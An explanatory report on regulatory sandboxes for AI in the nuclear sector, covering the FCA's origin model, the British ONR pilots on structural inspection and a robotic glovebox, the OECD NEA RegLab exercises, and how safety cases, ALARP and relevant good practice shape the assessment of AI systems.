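# Regulatory sandboxes for new technology in nuclear and other high-hazard industries, and their use with AI

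## Sandboxes, safety cases and the missing benchmark

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited arrangement in which a regulator and innovators examine or trial a new technology together under agreed conditions. The model comes from finance, and regulators of aviation, medicine and nuclear power have since adapted it. In nuclear power, a sandbox has so far meant a series of workshops, mainly on artificial intelligence (AI), in which regulators, site operators and technical specialists work out what evidence would show that a realistic but hypothetical use of the technology is safe.

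### From finance to nuclear sites

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, designed its sandbox in 2015 at the Treasury's request and opened it to applicants in June 2016. Its founding report, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), described a "safe space" where businesses could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". As Ferguson (2016) pointed out in a presentation for the FCA, providing financial services without authorisation is a criminal offence, so an unauthorised start-up could not lawfully try its product on real customers. The FCA therefore offered a restricted authorisation that covered only the test. Firms that were already authorised worried more about how the FCA would react to something new. They could ask for guidance on how the rules applied to their test, a letter promising no enforcement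 action over it, or a waiver of rules that the FCA had power to waive.

This is a live-trial sandbox, in which people use the technology in real or near-real conditions, under limits and supervision and sometimes with a legal exemption. One FCA example was automated investment advice. A firm would offer it to a limited number of customers, and a human adviser would review each recommendation before any trade went through.

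An advisory sandbox is a structured discussion of a realistic case, in which nobody deploys anything and the regulator relaxes no rules. Nuclear sandboxes have been advisory, although the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety and security at British nuclear sites, first described the idea in terms of trials. ONR took the idea from finance, and its *Approach to regulating innovation* (2020) proposed "safe and secure trialling and testing with ONR oversight". ONR and the Environment Agency then ran workshops on two possible uses of AI. The two regulators published the results in November 2023 as *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, and described the exercise as the first nuclear sandbox in the world.

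An international pilot followed in 2024. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD, then set up four exercises to run from 2025 to 2027. The NEA's project page, *International RegLab Project*, lists testing technology "in a controlled environment" among the aims. But *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) describes the cases as "hypothetical, but representative", so participants test an argument about the technology rather than the technology itself.

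### Why a nuclear site cannot simply copy a bank

The FCA could limit the harm from a failed test by capping the number of customers, requiring their informed consent and obliging the firm to compensate them. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives the example of firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies. In many of these tests, the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund if the funds went missing. Every firm also needed an exit plan so that it could close the test at any point. Refunds could not address damage to the financial system as a whole, so the FCA managed that risk by keeping tests small.

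These safeguards work poorly at a site that holds a large quantity of radioactive material. A refund cannot undo a serious release, and the people downwind have not consented to a trial. Even a small trial can create a large hazard if one faulty decision can affect the whole facility. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, uses the term "high hazard" for situations that could harm large numbers of people in a single event (*Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*).

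Such events are also rare, and a short trial gives little information about rare events. FCA tests ran in six-month periods. If a plant calls on a protective system once a year on average, a six-month trial will probably include no demands on it. A system with more frequent demands yields more data, but the evidence is still limited. After *n* independent demands without a failure, an analyst can claim with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure per demand is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a figure of one in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 demands without a failure, under conditions that match later service.

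Live trials are still possible in high-hazard work. Aviation and medicine use them, increasing exposure in stages, and many tasks on a nuclear site could go wrong without endangering anyone. But a trial can rarely provide all the evidence needed to show that a technology is safe.

### Goals, rules and the safety case

British law on nuclear safety, security and environmental protection is largely goal-setting. This kind of law states the required outcome and leaves the dutyholder (the organisation legally responsible for safety at a site or for an activity) to show how it will achieve it. Prescriptive law spells out what an organisation must do. For example, a fixed numerical limit on a worker's radiation dose is prescriptive, while the duty to restrict that worker's exposure so far as is reasonably practicable is goal-setting and still applies when the dose is below the limit.

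A dutyholder shows that it has met the goal with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the case must include the limits within which the operation must stay. For pipework that carries radioactive liquid, the licensee might argue that sound welds make a leak very unlikely and that a second barrier would hold any liquid that escaped. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several independent protections that must all fail before harm occurs.

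Claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) is a way of setting out a safety case. The claim might be that a weld has no defect large enough to cause a leak. The evidence is a radiograph, an image made by passing radiation through the metal, together with the radiographer's reading of it. The argument explains why a clean image supports the claim, so the licensee needs to know how often the method misses defects. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the report on a second British project, gives the current industry standard as a 90% probability of detecting a defect that calls for action, at 95% confidence. A method that only just meets this standard would miss one such defect in ten. CAE makes that gap explicit, and the licensee has to cover it elsewhere in the case.

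The British test of safety is whether risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test deliberately favours safety, because a dutyholder may decline a further precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Inspectors following ONR's guide, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ask what more the dutyholder could do and why it should not do it. The answer depends mainly on reasoned judgement, but arithmetic can help. Suppose that a second, independent reading of every weld image would cut the chance of a leak over the plant's life from 2% to 1%, and that a leak would do £10 million of harm. The expected benefit is 0.01 × £10 million, or £100,000.

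The law does not set a number for gross disproportion. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, a former head of HSE suggested multiplying the benefit by up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher. On those figures, the licensee could refuse the second reading if it cost more than £300,000 with only workers at risk, or more than about £1 million with the public at higher risk. ONR does not accept such a calculation as a complete ALARP argument, and it does not consider whether the company can afford the measure.

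Best available techniques (BAT) is the environmental counterpart of ALARP, and regulators use it to judge how well a site minimises its discharges and waste. The definition refers to the state of the art, with particular weight on comparable processes recently tried with success, scientific progress and economic feasibility. For example, staff at a site might separate intermediate-level from low-level waste by eye and confirm each choice with a radiation detector. That may be BAT today but no longer qualify once a more accurate machine has been used successfully elsewhere. Decades of precedent have not settled how to apply ALARP and BAT in proportion to the risk. Concern about cost and delay led the British government, the nuclear industry and its regulators to agree a common set of principles, which the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero published as *Ways of working principles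 to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*.

Inspectors and licensees rarely argue ALARP from scratch. They look to relevant good practice, the established standards and methods that a regulator accepts as a benchmark for judging compliance. For example, a licensee that properly applies a recognised weld inspection standard to the kind of weld it was written for has usually done enough. The practice only has to be good enough, and ONR tells its inspectors not to hold out for the best in the world. Codes that a regulator has formally approved carry the most weight, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written standards and, last, an industry's unwritten practices.

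Relevant good practice has no legal force of its own, and a dutyholder may choose another route, but ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors to treat good practice as the minimum standard. It also states that there may be no good practice for some hazards under safety-case regimes.

### The circular problem

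A new technology therefore faces a circular problem. Approval relies on relevant good practice, which develops as operators use a method and regulators scrutinise the results, but use on a licensed site needs approval. The definition of BAT is similarly circular, since it favours processes that somebody has already tried.

Where no good practice fits, the law allows a licensee to argue its case from first principles, but ONR then expects a fuller comparison of the options. The first applicant has to build an argument that later applicants can reuse, without knowing whether the regulator will find it sufficient. The FCA noted that in finance, too, delays from regulatory uncertainty fall disproportionately on first movers.

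This problem is acute for AI. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency observed that they had little established good practice to judge it by. ONR (2024) reported in a policy paper that nobody in the civil nuclear sector was using AI to deliver a critical safety or security function, so there was no operating record of such uses to learn from. In April 2026, ONR still described good practice as emerging and "yet to be validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny".

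The records that do exist also transfer poorly from one use to another. Much of a pump's twenty-year service record at one power station still applies at the next, but an AI system trained on images of one plant's welds may do worse on another's because its performance depends on its training data. Participants in the British pilot concluded that an operator who moves an AI system to a new task should presume the old training data inadequate until shown otherwise. The later project reached a slightly more optimistic conclusion, that the system would need fresh validation but general lessons from the first use could speed up the second.

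The circle is harder to break when more of the safety case rests on the AI. If conventional equipment already controls the risk, ONR asks the dutyholder to show only that a failure of the AI could not lead to harm. It expects much more if the AI performs a critical function. Licensees can therefore build up experience with modest uses first, though ONR warns that the lessons may carry over only in part to uses that depend more heavily on the AI. Research commissioned by ONR, also published in April 2026, found no suitable way to assure safety where a failure of the AI itself would have significant consequences, but it did find potential for a wide range of applications in which other technology backs up the AI.

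Goal-setting law can both help and hinder the adoption of AI. Nothing in it forbids AI, and ONR holds AI to the same principles as any other technology. After the second project, ONR concluded that a goal-setting framework accommodates new technology better than a rules-based one, where legislation and standards need time to catch up. That is plausible, but the project involved only British regulators and companies, so it had no rules-based regime for comparison. Prescriptive rules may exclude some innovators, but they make the limits clear. Under a goal-setting regime, innovators have to guess what evidence will be enough, and may guess too cautiously. ONR acknowledged in 2020 that some companies have preconceived ideas of what a regulator will accept, and so keep to old methods or over-design new ones.

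This largely explains why nuclear regulators chose the advisory form. The FCA could lift a legal prohibition on a financial start-up for the length of a test, but a British nuclear licensee with an AI proposal often faces no rule that would be useful to waive. It lacks a shared view of the evidence, and discussion can begin to provide one.

### What regulators want from a sandbox, and what they rule out

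Sefta and Smeatham list reducing regulatory uncertainty as the first aim of the NEA's exercises. Giving companies earlier advice is closely related, since they often bring ONR in when much of the design is complete and changes cause delay and expense. Regulators also want to learn, because few inspectors have assessed an AI system, and a sandbox lets them practise on a case where no decision depends on the answer. They can also test their own guidance, and the OECD NEA expressly invites them to look for gaps in their processes and standards. ONR places its sandboxes "outside normal regulatory interactions" and expects them to inform the guidance it later applies to everyone.

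The OECD NEA states that its exercises are not a short cut through existing procedures, a way to change regulation permanently, or an endorsement of a technology or process. It also aims to reduce the cost and time of entry for innovation. That aim is compatible with not offering a short cut only if the time saved comes from better-prepared applications rather than lighter scrutiny.

ONR similarly says that its own findings do not represent a formal regulatory position. ONR (2026) announced that an independent regulatory team would take any future decision on AI in the sector. Permissioning, the formal process by which a regulator allows an activity to start or change, is still to come. A firm in the FCA's sandbox could hold a letter protecting it from enforcement during its test, whereas a nuclear licensee leaves an advisory sandbox with a better idea of what to put in its safety case but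 no promise that ONR will accept it.

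## How a nuclear sandbox is run, step by step

ONR and the Environment Agency worked out the basic procedure in the 2022–23 pilot, and ONR's second project and the NEA's exercises have kept most of it. The participants choose an application of the technology and write a short statement of what it offers and why it is difficult. They then draft a mock assurance case, a hypothetical safety, security and environmental case with no legal effect. In a first workshop, called the sprint, they identify the hardest parts of that case. They examine those parts in longer workshops, called deep dives, and the organisers publish what they have learned.

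### Choosing the application

The pilot grew out of a panel of experts that ONR and the Advanced Nuclear Skills and Innovation Campus first convened in March 2022. The members came from the nuclear industry, medicine, fusion, national laboratories and universities, according to ONR (2022). At the first meeting, they decided they would learn more from specific uses of AI than from AI in general. They prepared examples for the second meeting, discussed and scored them, and adapted the two favourites to get more out of the workshops. ONR and the Environment Agency did not include the scores or criteria in their report, so outsiders cannot tell what the panel rejected or why.

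ONR chose its subjects differently the second time. Its funding bid, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), already named them as weld inspection and nuclear waste. In an interview with Hall in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, Paolo Picca, ONR's innovation lead, said that industry feedback had guided the choice and that, because time was short, ONR gave priority to ideas licensees had already explored internally. After winning the grant, ONR consulted outside organisations for three weeks, mainly to find partners who could contribute in the time available. Its final report does not list everyone it consulted, but ONR (2026) released a list of attendees that July in answer to a freedom of information request.

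When a sandbox uses ideas that companies are already developing, the companies can supply real detail. ONR called the real examples from its industrial partners "a key enabler". But companies tend to start with modest uses, and good practice is scarcest for ambitious ones. ONR had hoped to shift attention towards uses with more autonomy and greater safety significance, and it reported that the discussions explored more ambitious options than the industry had first proposed.

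Members of the NEA's project, known as RegLab (short for "regulatory laboratory"), are mostly national regulators, and they choose the topics. Companies then select and prepare the cases, with two other bodies coordinating their work, as Sefta and Smeatham describe. These are the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, and ISOP, an innovation network within the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

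### The problem and opportunity statement

The next document is only a few sentences long. In the pilot, it covered what the group would explore, why that would be useful, what stood in the way, and why a workshop would help. For a workshop on AI and plant data, the obstacle was that it is hard to predict where defects will appear and how they will grow in components that matter to nuclear safety. Licensees on the expert panel drafted these statements, and the workshop participants revised them.

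Both of the pilot's main statements needed rewriting. Participants worried that the one on structural inspection was too broad, and the organisers moved part of it to a separate workshop. The statement on the robotic glovebox (a sealed box in which robot arms handle radioactive material) had too little detail. It proposed AI "to inform operations to optimise robotic movements" but did not mention the material, the hazards or the human operator. The revised version specified a highly radioactive material, named leakage and danger to the operator as the main hazards, and set out two ways of dividing control between a person and the AI.

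These details show how much of the safety case would depend on the AI, so ONR's second project added a fuller description of each use, covering the workflow, how the site would operate the system and the operator's role. The organisers revised the statement, the description and the mock case together as they learned more, because a change to one often meant changing the others.

### The mock assurance case

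Adelard, a safety-case consultancy that is part of NCC Group, supplied the mock case for the pilot. The Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum (CINIF) paid for the contract, and specialists from the licensees helped with the content. The regulators therefore had an industry document to question, much as they would in a real assessment.

Adelard set out the case as claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim was that a system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. That is too general to test, so Adelard replaced it with two narrower claims. The first was that the system meets a stated set of requirements, and the second was that any system meeting them would be acceptable. Both have to hold, because a system can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements are bad.

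To support the claim about the specification, the licensee must show that the safety, security and environmental requirements are each sufficiently defined. Adelard then split the claim that the system meets its requirements into two, one about the start of operation and one about the future. ONR's second project used the same three main claims. These claims might work as follows for an AI system that reads images of welds.

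| Claim | Question for the licensee | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficiently defined | Which defects must the system find, how reliably, and in what kinds of weld and image? | Analysis of what happens if the system misses a defect; a specification that weld specialists have reviewed |
| The system meets the requirements initially | Does the finished system find those defects under site conditions? | Tests on images that the developers did not use in training |
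| The system meets the requirements in the future | How will the licensee know if performance falls, and what will it do? | Regular checks by a radiographer; control of changes; rules for repeating the tests |

Splitting the claims by time is useful because the last two need different kinds of evidence. The licensee can test a system before using it but cannot test it under next year's conditions, so it has to show that it will notice a relevant change and respond before the change causes harm. Suppose the system passes its tests in January and a contractor starts using a different X-ray detector in June. The January results are still correct, but they may no longer apply. If the licensee made only a single claim that "the system meets its requirements", good test results could obscure the lack of a plan for such a change.

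This problem affects even a "frozen" AI model, which does not learn after training. Participants in the pilot noted that conditions around such a model could still change, such as lighting, temperature, motor wear and the organisation's attitude to defects. Even small changes like these can greatly affect an AI system's performance. Repeating every test after every change would be impractical, so ONR's second project called for a proportionate way of deciding which changes require new tests.

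A mock case is limited as a rehearsal because it identifies the evidence a licensee would need, but nobody has to produce it. Adelard also built its case around the AI, tracing how it could affect the safety of the whole system, including its operators and surroundings. This kept the discussion on the AI, which was the unfamiliar part. The second project developed only a key fragment of each case, so a real applicant would have to complete the rest and make it fit the site's safety case.

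RegLab participants also write a mock case, but theirs covers safeguards as well, the measures against diverting nuclear material to weapons, as Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported.

### Why the sprint replaced a gradual build-up

The pilot's organisers first planned three workshops, each examining the safety and environment case in more detail than the last. They based the plan on generic design assessment, in which ONR and the Environment Agency review a new reactor design in stages. Discussions with the expert panel showed that if participants built up the structure of the case first and reached the evidence last, a serious problem might emerge only near the end of the project.

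One of the pilot's findings shows how that could have happened. The glovebox group concluded that it was not yet possible to put a reliability figure on an AI component. If the participants had spent two workshops developing an argument that needed such a figure, the third would have undone their work. Generic design assessment takes years, so an applicant has time to recover from such a setback, but the pilot lasted eight months.

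The organisers therefore borrowed from agile project management, in which a team works in short cycles, or sprints, and adjusts its plan after each one. They also borrowed from "shift-left" methods, in which teams look for problems earlier in a project. The new plan began with a sprint that covered the whole case in little depth. Most participants attended for both applications. They first challenged the problem statement, and Adelard then presented the outline of the mock case. The participants then filled in a shared chart with columns for key evidence, challenges, benefits and other comments. For the glovebox, the entries ranged from the force the box could withstand to how the site would eventually dispose of the robots.

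The group chose four topics for each application from this chart, and Adelard wrote a more detailed mock case for the deep dives. The sprint helps the group find difficult questions early, but the group also sets the agenda before anyone has studied them closely, so a problem that nobody thinks of on the day may never get a deep dive. ONR acknowledged after its second project that the short timetable had prevented work on other technical topics.

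The choice of topics may also depend on the template. In the pilot, the two applications produced very different topics, which the regulators took as a reason to prefer flexible principles to detailed rules. In the second project, weld inspection and waste had the same four topics. Three closely matched the three claims in the mock case, and the fourth was how people and AI would work together. A group that starts from a list of claims is likely to organise its discussion around that list, although the two uses also involved similar technology, which may explain all of the overlap.

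The pilot's organisers compared their plan with the way Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), ran its sandboxes, which it had by then been doing for three years. The CAA worked in cycles of building, testing and learning, and the two sides agreed that their methods were similar. The CAA's main advice was to expect failures. Many applications in its sandboxes had failed, but the process had still revealed their problems and benefits quickly. The exchange also highlighted the need for participants to share their views openly.

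That advice is harder to follow in an advisory sandbox, where nobody builds anything and an application can fail only if the participants recognise an obstacle and are willing to say so. The regulators also noted that the nuclear sector has relatively few licensees, a high level of compliance and flexible rules. They doubted that one form of sandbox would suit every regulator.

### The deep dives

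In the pilot's deep dives, participants considered what claims, arguments and evidence the safety case would need for each topic. They then judged whether the topic was a "show-stopper" under current regulation or whether a licensee could probably find enough evidence. They also looked for existing benchmarks and for further work that the industry and regulators should do. Participants included inspectors, licensees, and specialists in the particular application, AI, safety cases and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment).

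The pilot's organisers found that groups of about 15 had the most productive discussions. Before the workshops, they met regulators and industry participants separately so that people felt able to raise early doubts. Adelard's staff ran the discussions, questioned what people said and summarised the different views. The organisers reported that deliberately challenging participants to some extent made them more creative and brought out a wider range of opinion.

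In 2025–26, ONR changed the format to three kinds of session for each use case. It began with two-hour online meetings to confirm what the industrial partners wanted and what evidence they might need. A half-day online sprint followed, and then a full-day deep dive in person. The deep dives also compared each AI system with the conventional method, as a real ALARP or BAT argument would have to.

The one-day deep dive covered four topics, so each could get no more than about two hours, and each use case combined applications from two companies. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but cautioned that this conclusion was based on limited information. A day of discussion can reveal an obvious obstacle, but it is much less likely to reveal one that depends on design details or on test results that do not yet exist.

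Each RegLab deep dive lasts two days. About 30 people attended the first, in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They began by checking that everyone understood the application in the same way, which matters more when participants come from seven countries. They then worked in small groups and as a full group to identify obstacles, look for ways around them and suggest further work.

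### Writing up the results

A sandbox produces no decision, so people who did not take part benefit mainly through its published report. These reports give the conclusions, but usually not who disagreed or how strongly. ONR's report on the second project presents only ONR's views. The Environment Agency and HSE collaborated on the text, but the other partners had little time to comment and "provided only limited input", so readers cannot assume that the companies agreed with every finding.

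Publication can also take months. Nuclear News reported the release of the first RegLab report in April 2026, about six months after the Toronto workshop. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants recommended in the report setting up working groups to write the guidance on good practice that the sandbox had found to be missing.

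In the bid for its second project, ONR proposed to explore a framework for judging how ready an AI application was for regulatory assessment. Licensees had complained that uncertainty about the regulator's response made new technology a risky choice for a project manager, even where safety was not the concern. The criteria might include how well the developer understood the ways the application could fail, whether independent safeguards existed, and whether other industries had experience with it. The final report does not set out such a framework, but lists work on "wider frameworks" among its next steps.

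### Four exercises compared

Governments, regulators and industry bodies have so far supported four nuclear sandboxes on AI.

| | First British pilot | International pilot | Second British project | RegLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 2022–23, eight months | November 2024 | September 2025 to March 2026, seven months | March 2025 to August 2027, four rounds |
| **Participants** | Groups of about 15 | British, Canadian and US regulators, with licensees, AI suppliers and international bodies | More than 20 people from ten organisations | Members from seven countries; about 30 people at the first deep dive |
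| **Subjects** | Structural inspection; robotic glovebox | AI that plans maintenance; AI that writes safety documents | Weld inspection; nuclear waste | Plant monitoring in the first round |
| **Funding or support** | £170,950 government grant, plus money from CINIF | EPRI, ISOP and the Canadian Nuclear Society | £261,028 government grant; companies covered their own costs | Regulators, their technical support bodies and national laboratories |
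| **Organisers** | ONR and the Environment Agency, with Adelard as facilitator | EPRI as coordinator | ONR, with other regulators and outside AI specialists | NEA, with EPRI and ISOP |

The British exercises examined how a licensee could satisfy British regulators, so participants had a common legal test. International exercises have no common test because each country has its own. The 2024 pilot instead focused on governance and the role people should play in decisions involving AI. RegLab members take the findings back to their own national and international technical committees, according to the OECD NEA, and each country decides what to do with them.

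RegLab's members are the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Spain and the United States, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. At their first meeting, in April 2025, they discussed lessons from the earlier pilots and worked on topics for the first two rounds, the NEA reported. Later subjects include cyber security and the use of AI in preparing safety cases. The NEA scheduled the second deep dive for May 2026 in South Korea.

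The British and international methods are similar because experience has passed between them in both directions. David Smeatham was ONR's innovation lead when ONR won the grant for the first pilot. By September 2025 he was presenting RegLab and listing an address at Ennuvo, an organisation that takes part in RegLab and hosts the project's first report. ONR, in turn, drew on RegLab and on an Ennuvo handbook when it designed its second project.

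### Money, time and staff

Both British sandboxes depended on competitive grants from central government. The first grant came from the £12 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, and the second from the AI Capability Fund, which offered up to £3.6 million to regulators and local authorities. ONR (2025) put its share of the second at £261,028. According to the bid, the grant would cover ONR's project team and technical specialists, the contractor, the meetings and some of the time of other regulators. Licensees paid for their own staff and travel, so the grants understate the full cost.

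Competitive funding also gives the funder control of the timetable. ONR had planned its second project assuming approval by the end of July 2025. The government did not announce the successful bids until 4 September, and the project still had to finish by the end of March, so it lost about five weeks. ONR said that the short timetable limited the use of other British examples and left less room for suppliers and outside experts to take part, though it did not think this had fundamentally affected the outcome. More than 70 people had attended the original launch meeting, so there was interest.

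Remote meetings save travel, but in the first pilot, people who joined by video found it harder to take part, and the organisers recommended meeting in person where possible. A shared electronic board worked well, however, because many people could add ideas at once. ONR's later arrangement, with short preparatory sessions online and the deep dives in person, is a sensible compromise.

The demand for specialist staff is harder to reduce. The second project needed experts in safety, security, environmental protection, engineering, human factors, chemistry and nuclear liability, among other subjects, as well as staff to handle contracts, finance and communications. By comparison, an ONR "innovation café" lasts an hour and an expert panel typically ends with a single paper, according to ONR's *Innovation pathways*. A sandbox takes months, so it makes sense only where a panel would be too general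 and a formal application would be premature.

ONR has concluded that relying on grants could prevent it from running sandboxes when the industry needs them, and it is considering three alternatives. Under the first, the industry would pay, perhaps through a forum where the companies' heads of innovation would agree on priorities. That could provide steadier funding, but it would give the companies more influence over which questions the regulator studies.

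ONR could also create a smaller exercise, between an expert panel and a full sandbox, in which a few participants would test an idea early and look for fundamental flaws. This would be cheaper and quicker, and would keep the sprint's most useful feature, but it would probably lose some of the variety of opinion that the first pilot's organisers considered vital.

The remaining option is for companies to run sandboxes themselves, choosing their own problems and timetable, and invite regulators to contribute on particular points. ONR expects that the results might differ from those of a sandbox led by regulators. Inspectors would probably learn less, for example, if they attended only part of the discussion. ONR set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for reviewing the options.

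A good handbook would make any of these easier to run, and ONR promised one as part of the second project. Picca told Hall that it would explain how to run a sandbox and what licensees could expect from taking part. In May 2026, ONR said it was still finalising the handbook, which was also due in the fourth quarter. It does not appear to have been published by early December. ONR may not intend to release the whole document, since its project report describes the handbook as a help to "our organisations", meaning the regulators.

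## The first British pilot: structural inspection and a robotic glovebox

The first British sandbox examined the use of AI in structural inspection and in a robotic glovebox. Inspection software would help engineers decide where to look for defects, and a mistake might stay hidden for years. The glovebox software would guide or control a robot arm, so a mistake could do damage within seconds. The detailed examinations were due in the summer of 2023, according to ONR's *Expert panel sessions explore use of AI in nuclear sector* (2023). ONR's later work on AI builds on the participants' findings.

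### Deciding where to inspect

Structural integrity is the ability of a component such as a pipe or pressure vessel to carry its loads without failing. Inspectors try to find defects before they grow large enough to threaten it. ONR and the Environment Agency estimate that human inspectors, supported by modelling, currently have about a 90% probability of detecting a defect. The proposed AI system would use plant data either as an adviser, recommending places to inspect, or as a supervisor, which could also rule out places so that nobody would inspect them.

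The supervisor role is attractive because existing inspection programmes may be more cautious than they need to be. Dropping an unnecessary inspection frees staff for a more useful one and may spare an inspector some radiation exposure. A licensee could therefore argue that inspecting less in one place still keeps risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The two roles differ when the AI is wrong. Suppose a plant has 100 defects, each in a different place, and inspectors find 90% of the defects in the places they examine. If they examine every place, they find about 90. If an AI supervisor wrongly rules out ten of the places with defects, they find about 81. An adviser that only adds places to the existing programme cannot lower the total in this way, although it might distract inspectors or make them overconfident.

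An AI supervisor's mistakes are also hard to discover, because nobody inspects the places it has ruled out. The licensee would have to keep inspecting a sample of those places, or gather enough evidence while the AI was still only an adviser.

The participants compared four workflows. In the existing one, a panel of experts decides what to do based on the results of manual and automatic inspections. In the most modest change, a machine-learning system would read the inspection reports and give the panel one more input. A bolder version would bypass the panel and let the system make individual decisions that people could review. In the most ambitious version, instruments would monitor the component continuously and the system would make a stream of decisions that nobody reviewed.

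The group expected AI to remain offline for now, so that its output could not affect the plant unless a person acted on it. Human experts would still decide highly significant matters. One suggestion was that a panel member should represent the AI system in discussions, presumably to answer questions about its data and limits.

A separate workshop on plant data graded the possible uses by the importance of the component:

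- For components of low safety significance, machine learning could inform automated processes and let engineers prove a concept safely.
- For more significant components, it could help to optimise safety margins, provided that engineers treated the uncertainty conservatively.
- For the most significant, ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in a safety case. It might still offer insight into component data and show how conservative the existing margins are.

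ONR's guidance encourages a deterministic approach for components that must be highly reliable, which broadly means showing that they can withstand severe conditions instead of calculating how likely they are to fail. Engineers usually make such an analysis cautious by choosing pessimistic values. The group thought it would be difficult to say how conservative an AI system's output was. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a research report for ONR, suggests one reason: the behaviour of most machine-learning systems does not vary steadily with their inputs. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a more pessimistic input will produce a more pessimistic answer.

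The modest workflows also rely on users being willing to disagree with the software. Participants wanted users to begin in "a spirit of distrust", but recognised that people tend to trust technology. They thought operators might eventually have to justify overruling the AI. That would shift the burden of proof onto the operator at a time when the AI's good record had made people less inclined to check it.

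### A glovebox that can survive its robot

The second application was for processing a highly radioactive material. Technicians did this by hand, which was laborious and exposed them to radiation. The participants considered two ways for a robot to do the work. In one, a person would operate its arms remotely, and the AI would make the controls resist movements that would cause a collision. In the other, the robot would carry out whole tasks by itself while a person supervised from a distance.

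A trial safety case written as an input to the sandbox shows how a collision might happen. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) added a hypothetical AI system to the design of a real glovebox with two robot arms. Cameras would help the AI identify a radioactive sample and take it through cutting, cleaning and packaging. Engineers using SACE, a University of York method for autonomous systems, compare the real situation at each decision with the system's interpretation of it, because hazards arise where the two differ.

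In one scenario, an arm is carrying an object and its own mounting frame is in the way. If the arm continues, it could damage the frame and breach the containment. The team therefore required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. Because this depends on locating the frame, the requirement may lead to further requirements on the machine-vision system, and the safety case would then depend on learned software again.

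The sandbox group concluded that the key engineering change for autonomous operation would be to replace the glovebox with a containment that would keep material in even if the AI chose a bad movement. Designers would calculate the greatest force the arm could exert in any fault, including while holding a tool, and build the walls to withstand it. They could also make the arm weaker or arrange the equipment so that the arm could not hit the containment.

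Adelard later described this as showing that a system is safe for every possible output of its AI component. The approach is practical only where engineers can establish the full range of outputs, which physical limits make much easier. It does not show that the AI performs well, because a random number generator connected to the same arm would also pass. The licensee would still have to show that the AI did the job better than a conventional system.

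A strong glovebox wall would not prevent every hazard. The sprint participants asked whether a robot might be strong enough to change the form of the material, or might introduce a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons and can make a chain reaction easier to sustain. An accidental chain reaction would endanger people nearby even if the containment held. The arm could also drop things or create more dust and waste than a technician would. The group suggested monitoring the dust and waste, and using a conventional system to confirm each movement of the arm. The regulators acknowledged that some such controls would be hard to add to existing equipment.

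People would take over only if the AI failed. The system would put itself into a safe state and signal the fault clearly, and the operator would then have enough time to decide whether to reassess the situation, recover the task or carry out maintenance. This avoids relying on a supervisor to spot a bad movement and stop it within seconds. But it requires a safe state to exist, and participants in the sprint listed that as an open question. A stopped arm may still be holding a radioactive object, and somebody may need to replace a failed camera inside the box. Inspection software has no real equivalent of this handover, because a missed defect raises no alarm.

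The glovebox may not need AI. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators discussed a similar example and suggested that the risk of the AI damaging containment might be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower dose to operators. But much of that benefit comes from moving the operator away from the box, which a remotely controlled arm can do without AI. Engineers have since used such an arm in two gloveboxes at Sellafield, where it performed a complex series of tasks with the containment intact, according to *Robo-world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean-up is in safe hands*.

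To be worth using, AI would have to bring benefits such as fewer collisions, more consistent work or longer operating hours. Longer hours could matter, since demand for trained glovebox operators often exceeds supply. Yet Mulvana and colleagues found that ordinary pre-programmed automation could easily replace the autonomous decisions in a significant number of cases. They also expected the AI safety case to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance, at least at first. This is an early estimate, made when they had completed about 40% of a project they had already cut to four tasks.

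### Why the group refused to put a number on the AI

Nuclear engineers often assign a probability of failure to a protective component and use it to calculate the plant's overall risk. The glovebox group did not think an AI component could be given such a probability. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard grade for the reliability of a safety function, had failed. The group also feared that a number could "drive the wrong behaviours", perhaps because people might rely on it and stop questioning the system.

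A developer can measure how often a model is wrong in a test, but it is harder to claim that the result will hold in service. A model tends to do better on the kinds of input that were common in its training data, so its failure rate can change when the mix of inputs changes, even if every input is still within the permitted range. "Failure" can also be hard to define, since developers often use AI for tasks they cannot fully specify. An engineer also cannot infer the failure rate from the confidence score that some models attach to an answer, which Adelard warns against treating as a probability.

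The pilot therefore applied the reliability claim to the whole system, including its conventional protection, rather than to the AI component. The licensee would ask whether that system met its functional requirements to the defined reliability and whether people could recognise its failures. The licensee would also benchmark the system's performance, including at the extremes of the operating envelope. The group allowed a narrow exception for robots with many hours of industrial service, whose record might support a modest reliability claim.

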